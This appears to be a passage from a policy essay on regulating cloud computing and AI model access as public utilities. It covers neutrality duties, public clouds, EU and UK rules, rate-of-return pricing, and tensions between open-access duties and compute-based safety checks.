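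Portability and interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. Portability lets a customer move its data to another provider, and interoperability lets services from different providers work together continuously. In Ramzanali's example, a life sciences company could keep its data on Amazon's cloud, analyze it with Microsoft's tools, train a model on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and run the finished model on Google's cloud. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would publish an annual list of the kinds of products that must interoperate.

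The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce the bill's rules without a new commission, and injured customers could sue for three times their losses. The bill would make moving data out free, but it would not set the general price of computing. In both enforcement and pricing, it is closer to antitrust law than to the regulation of an electric company, whose rates a commission approves in advance.

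The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly research group, had published similar recommendations in May 2025. Its report *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, by Max von Thun and Claire Lavin, called for structural separation, neutrality and interoperability, and Ramzanali cites it on all three. In *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, the institute extends the argument to AI in general, citing railroad and telecommunications regulation as its model.

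### Neutrality for AI models

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a nondiscrimination duty for companies that sell outside developers access to their AI models. The duty would forbid unreasonable or unjust differences in price, speed and service quality among similar customers, including the model company's own applications. Suppose a model company sells a coding tool and also sells model access to the maker of a rival tool. If it gave its own tool faster responses at busy times, it would have to offer the rival the same speed on the same terms or justify the difference. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* describes an act of Congress as the most straightforward way to impose the rule, and Ramzanali and Rajan's paper includes sample legislation.

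Ramzanali and Rajan's main case is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool relied by default on Anthropic's Claude models. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the startup's access to Claude, and Anthropic executives said openly that they did not want to help their chief competitor. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic also stood to gain from a weaker Windsurf because it had its own coding product, Claude Code.

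The case shows that a model company can harm a business that depends on it, but not whether the cutoff was unfair. Many companies would be reluctant to supply a business that their main rival was about to own. A neutrality rule would allow the cutoff only if that was a reasonable ground for refusing service. Ramzanali and Rajan accept some refusals, such as denying service to criminal groups, but a regulator or court would have to decide the harder cases.

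They also describe conflicts of interest that have led to no known abuse. For example, OpenAI's startup fund invested in Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models, which gives OpenAI a reason to favor Harvey over other legal startups.

One objection is that model companies overtake each other too often for any of them to have lasting power. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the result may be a "serial monopoly", in which each company exploits its customers during its short time in the lead. The market figures they cite offer mixed support, because spending is concentrated but a large part of it moved in two years. OpenAI had about half of spending on model access at the end of 2023. In 2025, Anthropic had 40 percent, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. A short cutoff can still ruin a startup, so the Windsurf case is better evidence for the rule than the market shares are.

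*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) adds a reason to regulate other terms of service as well as price. Model companies sell inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, with different speeds, usage limits and features. If inference becomes a bottleneck, a company could hold back rivals by adjusting those terms without changing its published prices. The argument applies only if a bottleneck develops, which is an appropriate condition while most developers can still switch models.

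Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) later recommended much the same rule in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 net neutrality rules that Rahman discussed.

### Public clouds and public models

Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public option for cloud computing that would compete with private providers to rent capacity to researchers and companies. They expect it to restrain private prices and to serve people whose aims differ from those of large firms. Competition can also improve the public provider, and they cite a 1977 study of garbage collection in Minneapolis, where the city's crews became more productive once private contractors worked alongside them. Garbage collection needs far less capital than cloud computing, so the study supports the general case for competition between public and private providers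 more than it supports their specific plan.

A publicly funded service isn't always a public option in this sense. The National AI Research Resource, an American program to give researchers computing power and data, could run its own machines or buy time from commercial clouds. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that if it mainly bought time, public money would strengthen the companies that a public option is supposed to compete with. They prefer publicly run capacity, or a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government own as a cooperative.

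Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2025 study by Sitaraman and the policy analyst Karun Parek of public AI programs in nine countries. Some governments invest in AI or form partnerships with private firms, while others run AI resources themselves. Only government-run resources clearly fit Rahman's definition of a public option, because a subsidy alone leaves users dependent on the same private providers.

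Building a public cloud would be expensive. According to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Joel Dodge argued in 2024 that the president could acquire the necessary hardware under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industrial supply.

The other proposal is to wait for a crash. *After the AI Crash* (2026) recommends that Congress turn "stranded" data centers, which can no longer earn back what they cost, into a public cloud. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash* explains that Congress could authorize agencies to buy the assets of insolvent data center companies. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build data centers and fails, and the government buys them for $3 billion. The public cloud could charge much less than the original owner because it would have to recover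 only $3 billion. The same paper proposes a firewall, which it calls a Glass-Steagall for AI after the 1933 banking law. The plan for stranded data centers has no immediate use, since spending on cloud services was still growing quickly in late 2026.

### Cloud rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union already imposes some of these obligations. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers. A provider can require no more than two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically unworkable. Until January 12, 2027, it may charge no more than its own costs for the switch. After that date, it may not charge any switching fees, including egress fees.

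The Data Act also requires providers of basic computing infrastructure to help customers get comparable results from their new provider, and requires open interfaces for other cloud services. National authorities enforce these rules. The act covers much less than Ramzanali's bill because it does not stop cloud companies from owning AI businesses or offering committed-spend discounts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of the switching rules for customized services under older contracts.

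The Commission is also considering stronger regulation of the two largest providers. On November 18, 2025, it opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Neither service met the law's usual numerical thresholds. A gatekeeper has six months to comply with duties that include limits on favoring its own products. The Commission opened a third investigation into whether those duties suit cloud computing, because lawmakers wrote them largely with consumer platforms in mind.

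Britain has taken a similar approach. After Ofcom's 2023 study, the Competition and Markets Authority investigated the cloud market. In July 2025, its inquiry group recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status". That status would allow the authority to write conduct rules for each company, for example on fees for moving data out of its cloud or the terms for running Microsoft software on rival clouds.

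The United States has no comparable law for cloud computing. Jayapal's 2021 Ending Platform Monopolies Act passed the House Judiciary Committee but never became law. Ramzanali thinks it would probably have applied to the three big cloud companies. By late 2024 the FTC was investigating Microsoft's bundling of cloud and other products, but an antitrust case can address only the conduct of the company involved. The FCC's experience with net neutrality suggests that an agency would also have trouble acting without Congress. The FCC restored its net neutrality rules in 2024, but a federal appeals court rejected their legal basis in 2025.

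### Electricity regulation

American utility commissions regulate one input to AI, the electricity that data centers buy. As data centers use more power, states have to decide who pays for the new power plants and lines. In a January 2026 paper published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Matthew McHale and Hannah Wiseman propose nine ways to protect households from higher bills and keep the grid reliable.

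These rules treat the cloud company as a customer of a utility. If a commission makes Amazon pay for a new power line, neighboring households may save money, but a startup that rents Amazon's computers gains no right to fair prices or equal service. Ramzanali leaves energy outside the scope of the cloud paper but recommends that a comprehensive law address it.

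## How would utility duties on compute work, and where could they fail?

State commissions set electricity prices through rate-of-return regulation, and a regulator who wanted to control the price of computing power would probably start with the same method. Few current proposals go that far, but price control is a traditional part of utility law, and Yoo (2018) argues in *Common Carriage's Domain* that milder duties don't work without it.

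### Setting a price for an hour of computing

The regulator first decides how much revenue the company may collect in a year:

permitted revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (permitted return × capital invested)

Operating costs include wages, electricity and repairs. Depreciation spreads the purchase price of equipment over its useful life, and the permitted return pays investors for the use of their money. As Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* explains, a utility may recover only operating costs it incurred prudently, so the regulator can refuse to make customers pay for waste. The regulator then solves what American Affairs calls "one big division problem", dividing the permitted revenue by expected sales to get a price.

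A hypothetical cloud company has just spent $10 billion on equipment, including 200,000 AI chips that customers use 70 percent of the time, or about 1.23 billion chip-hours a year. It spends $1 billion a year on operations, and the regulator permits a 10 percent return. Ignoring taxes, the first-year price then depends on how long the regulator expects the equipment to last.

| | Five-year life | Three-year life |
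|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Depreciation | $2.00 billion | $3.33 billion |
| Return | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Permitted revenue | $4.00 billion | $5.33 billion |
| Price per chip-hour | $3.26 | $4.35 |

The company owns the same equipment in both cases, but the regulator's guess about when it will become obsolete changes the price by a third. A two-year error hardly matters for a water main, which lasts for decades.

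Suppose the regulator assumes the chips will last five years, but they become worthless after three. The company has recovered only $6 billion of its $10 billion, so either later customers pay for worthless chips or investors lose $4 billion. If the regulator assumes three years and the chips last five, customers in the first three years pay for all the equipment, and customers in the last two pay only the operating costs, about 82 cents an hour.

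Yoo describes an old dispute that makes this harder, over whether a regulator should base prices on what the company paid for its equipment (historical cost) or on what equivalent equipment would cost today (replacement cost). Suppose that after a year the same computing power costs $6 billion. If the equipment has a five-year life, the second-year price is $3.10 under historical cost and $2.28 under replacement cost. The lower price better shows customers whether to buy their own chips, but it doesn't let the company recover what it spent. The regulator also has to settle disagreements between experts about what a hypothetical data center would cost.

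The price also depends on a forecast of demand. If the regulator sets $3.26 and customers use the chips only 50 percent of the time, the company falls $1.14 billion short, which is more than its permitted return. If they use them 90 percent of the time, it collects $1.14 billion too much. Knowledge Problem argues that rate-of-return regulation works tolerably well when demand grows slowly and predictably, which is not true of cloud computing. A regulator could correct the price every year, but then customers would pay for forecasting errors made the year before.

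### The incentive to overbuild

Rate-of-return regulation can also distort what a company builds. Suppose the invented company can raise money at 8 percent while the regulator permits a return of 10 percent. Each extra $1 billion of investment then earns $20 million a year above the cost of capital, so the company has a reason to buy equipment that its customers don't need. Economists call this the Averch-Johnson effect, after the two who described it in 1962.

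The company may also choose an expensive solution over a cheap one. Suppose it can meet new demand either by buying $1 billion of chips or by paying engineers $150 million a year to make its software more efficient. If the chips last five years, they cost customers $300 million in the first year, with $200 million for depreciation and $100 million for the company's return. The engineers would cost customers half as much, but the company would earn no profit on them because it only recovers their salaries.

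Markovits argues in *"Public Utility" Regulation* that the effect takes so many forms that a regulator would have to control nearly all of a utility's decisions to prevent it. He also disputes the usual assumption that every such distortion is inefficient, because other markets have distortions too. Some overbuilding could help startups that now wait for scarce chips, though it would also use more electricity.

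If the regulator sets the permitted return too low, the company will build too little. At 7 percent, it would lose $10 million a year on each extra $1 billion it invested. The regulator therefore needs a good estimate of the cost of capital, which is hard to make in an industry whose future profits are so uncertain.

### Common carriage for computing power and AI models

Yoo's five conditions for successful common carriage are a commodity product, simple interfaces, stable technology, a finished network and steady demand. The first two make it easier for a regulator to compare what two customers received. The comparison is much harder when the supplier and customer have to coordinate closely.

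The telephone industry shows what can go wrong. The FCC required AT&T to connect rival long-distance companies to its local networks on equal terms. AT&T could still obstruct them by taking longer to set up lines for their new subscribers, and rivals also complained about how many digits their customers had to dial. The FCC had to investigate the technical question behind each complaint.

Basic computing power meets the first two conditions fairly well. One hour on a given model of chip is much like another, and customers can measure the speed they receive. The comparison is harder for large training runs, which need thousands of chips close together with fast connections between them, so the same number of scattered chips is not an equal substitute. Computing power does badly on the other three conditions, because the chips keep changing, companies are still building data centers quickly,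 and nobody can forecast demand well.

Access to AI models has a simple interface but is much less of a commodity. Yoo's evidence from cable television suggests how a company might respond to a price cap. When the government limited the price of basic cable, listed prices fell, but so did the number and quality of channels. The studies he cites found that quality-adjusted prices rose. A model company could similarly keep its listed price and answer requests with a smaller model. A regulator could test for this but would have to repeat the tests after every update.

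Yoo doesn't say how much weight each condition should have, so failing some of them doesn't settle whether utility duties would work for compute. Changing technology and unpredictable demand mainly make it harder to set prices, but they interfere less with checking whether two customers who ordered the same chips waited equally long. Yoo also warns that access duties can discourage investment, because competitors can wait to see which projects succeed and then demand to use them. This is a stronger objection to making a company share data centers that it built for itself than to regulating capacity that it already rents to the public.

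### Equal treatment without price control

Supporters of utility duties can answer much of this by pointing out that neither Ramzanali's cloud bill nor the neutrality rule for AI models sets general prices. But this does not answer Yoo's objection that a company can exclude rivals by charging everyone the same high price.

Suppose a chip-hour of computing costs a cloud company $4 to provide, and the company charges everyone $10, including its own AI division. The $6 markup that the AI division pays goes to the cloud division, so the parent company is no worse off. An independent AI developer pays the same markup and gets none of it back, so it is at a disadvantage even though the company charges everyone the same price.

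Yoo notes that even Tom Wheeler, who said the FCC's 2015 net neutrality order did not regulate rates, wanted the agency to keep the power to review rates after complaints. Wheeler told a Senate committee that removing this power would gut the order. Reviewing prices after complaints is less demanding than setting every price in advance, but the regulator still has to decide what price is reasonable.

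Yoo is right about the incentive but understates what an equal-treatment rule can do. Under the rule, a cloud company that raises the price for one rival also has to raise it for banks, retailers and other customers, and some of them will leave for another cloud. This makes it more expensive to exclude a rival. The protection is weaker for the largest training clusters, because the only "similarly situated" customers may be a few AI developers that all compete with the cloud company.

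Structural separation would avoid this problem, but Yoo objects that common ownership often benefits consumers. He cites Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade's 2007 survey of research, which found vertical integration efficient under most circumstances. That is a good reason to ask what a breakup would lose, such as coordination between the engineers who build data centers and those who train models. But a survey across many industries can't show that the benefits outweigh the harm in this one.

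Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* describes how railroads secretly gave large customers such as Standard Oil rebates of up to 50 percent, while farmers and small businesses paid the full price. Standard accounts and more transparent rates effectively ended the practice. Ramzanali's rules on published prices and volume discounts follow the same reasoning.

Yoo warns that requiring published prices and banning private discounts can help sellers collude. Members of a cartel are tempted to win customers with secret discounts, and published prices let the others catch them. This is a serious objection to banning private discounts because there are only three large cloud companies. Companies could instead file their prices confidentially with a regulator, but then customers couldn't compare them.

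### Open access and safety checks

A duty to serve everyone also conflicts with proposals to use cloud companies as a checkpoint for dangerous AI. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that compute providers protect AI models from theft, keep records of large customers' computing use, verify what those customers are doing, and cut off those that break the rules.

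Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before training a model above a certain size. The cloud provider would check the developer's identity and withhold access to its chips until it saw proof of the notice. During training, it would use billing and hardware data to estimate how much computing the developer had used. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably do this for large training runs. But providers can't currently check what data went into a model without seeing the developer's code or data.

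Heim and colleagues' plan applies only to customers working on frontier AI. They developed it partly around an American executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but other governments could use the same method.

Some of the plan depends on the provider's own judgment. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could add safety conditions to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for the government. A provider with its own AI business could then delay a rival's training run and cite safety as the reason. The checks would cover only customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, but those customers are the most likely to build models that compete with the provider's own.

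Portability also conflicts with oversight of large customers. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer could avoid the rules by dividing its work among several providers, and Ramzanali's interoperability rules would make it easier to use several clouds at once. Providers would need a common way to report large customers' computing use so that an authority could add up the total.

Supporters of common carriage can reply that carriers have never had to accept dangerous business. The FCC's 2010 and 2015 rules against blocking internet traffic protected only lawful content and devices that did not harm the network. Airlines, which Heim and colleagues use as a model, check passengers' identities and refuse to board people who break specified rules. A law could similarly require providers to serve every AI developer that meets published safety conditions and refuse any that doesn't.

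This is a good answer when the condition is easy to verify, such as whether a developer has a license. It is less convincing when a provider acts on suspicion, because publishing every warning sign would help people avoid detection. The law could let a provider suspend a suspicious customer immediately and then require a public authority to review the decision within days. Even a short suspension could hurt an honest developer, but the cloud company would not have the final say over its competitor's access.

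The law would also have to define the service carefully. Yoo cites a 1976 appeals court decision holding that a company is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether and on what terms to deal. A cloud company might therefore argue that its individual safety checks exempt it from any duty to serve. Congress could prevent this by stating that safety checks don't remove the duty. Agreeing on the safety conditions would be harder, and without agreed conditions providers would fall back on their own terms of service.

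### Regulatory capture

Critics who warn that companies will capture their regulators often point to the early telephone industry. One example is Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog critical of technology regulation. When Theodore Vail became AT&T's president in 1907, the company faced many local competitors. He accepted regulation in exchange for a national monopoly.

In the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, AT&T agreed to stop buying independent telephone companies and to let competitors connect to its network. But regulators let it buy a system if it sold another to an independent company, so the companies could trade systems until each had a territory to itself. Samuel Insull, who ran a large electricity business, had made a similar calculation in 1910, when he argued that electric companies should accept "the obligations of monopoly" to prevent cities from taking them over (Phenomenal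 World, 2026).

AI companies have plenty of money to influence regulators. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, report that the companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 American elections. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call for a new expert agency because the government relies on laws written for other industries. Such an agency would understand the technology better, but it would also deal constantly with the same few companies.

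The best safeguard is to choose rules that companies would find hard to turn into protection from competition. AT&T benefited because regulators accepted separate territories, and none of the main cloud proposals would give a provider an exclusive territory. A ban on owning both a cloud and an AI business leaves an agency less to negotiate than a price formula does. Ramzanali's bill also lets state attorneys general and injured customers sue, so a company could not escape it by winning over one federal agency. Jayapal's charter plan would be easier to turn into protection from competition, because companies would need permission to operate and Congress itself would decide whether to grant it to the largest ones.

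Critics also sometimes treat any benefit to business as evidence of capture. Sitaraman points out that utility law has often been meant to help businesses, such as by giving them reliable service at fair prices. A better test is whether the rules keep out competitors or let the regulated company charge more. AT&T's history is a good reason to apply that test to each proposed rule, but it doesn't show that every rule would fail.

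### Constitutional limits on rates

If a government sets prices too low, a utility can challenge them in court as confiscatory, meaning they take its property without fair payment. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Supreme Court held that utilities were entitled to a reasonable return on the fair value of their property. The ruling led to long disputes over what the property was worth.

The Court gave regulators more freedom in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), holding that courts should examine the overall result of a rate order, whatever method the regulator had used. But the limit remained, and in *Jersey Central* (1987) a federal appeals court required the federal energy regulator to hold a hearing on whether a utility's rates balanced the interests of investors and customers. The utility could not raise long-term capital and had paid no dividends for four years.

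It is unclear whether a cloud company would have the same right. Macey and Richardson write in *The Public Law of Public Utilities* that courts reserve it for the kinds of business that governments regulated as utilities in the early twentieth century. Macey and Richardson find this hard to justify, since the Supreme Court decided in the 1930s that legislatures could regulate prices in almost any industry. A cloud company would argue that a government that imposes a utility's duties must also grant a utility's protections. If Congress required rates to be "just and reasonable", the company could also challenge its rates under that statute.

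This right mainly limits price control. A rule that two customers must wait equally long for chips does not set a rate of return, so a company would need some other legal ground to challenge it. Even for price control, *Hope* leaves a regulator considerable room for error. If the regulator in the worked example assumed the chips would last five years and they failed after three, the company could sue over the unrecovered $4 billion. The court would ask whether the rates as a whole still let the company pay its costs and attract investors. The regulator could lower the risk of losing by assuming a three-year life from the start, but customers would then pay $4.35 an hour in the first year instead of $3.26.
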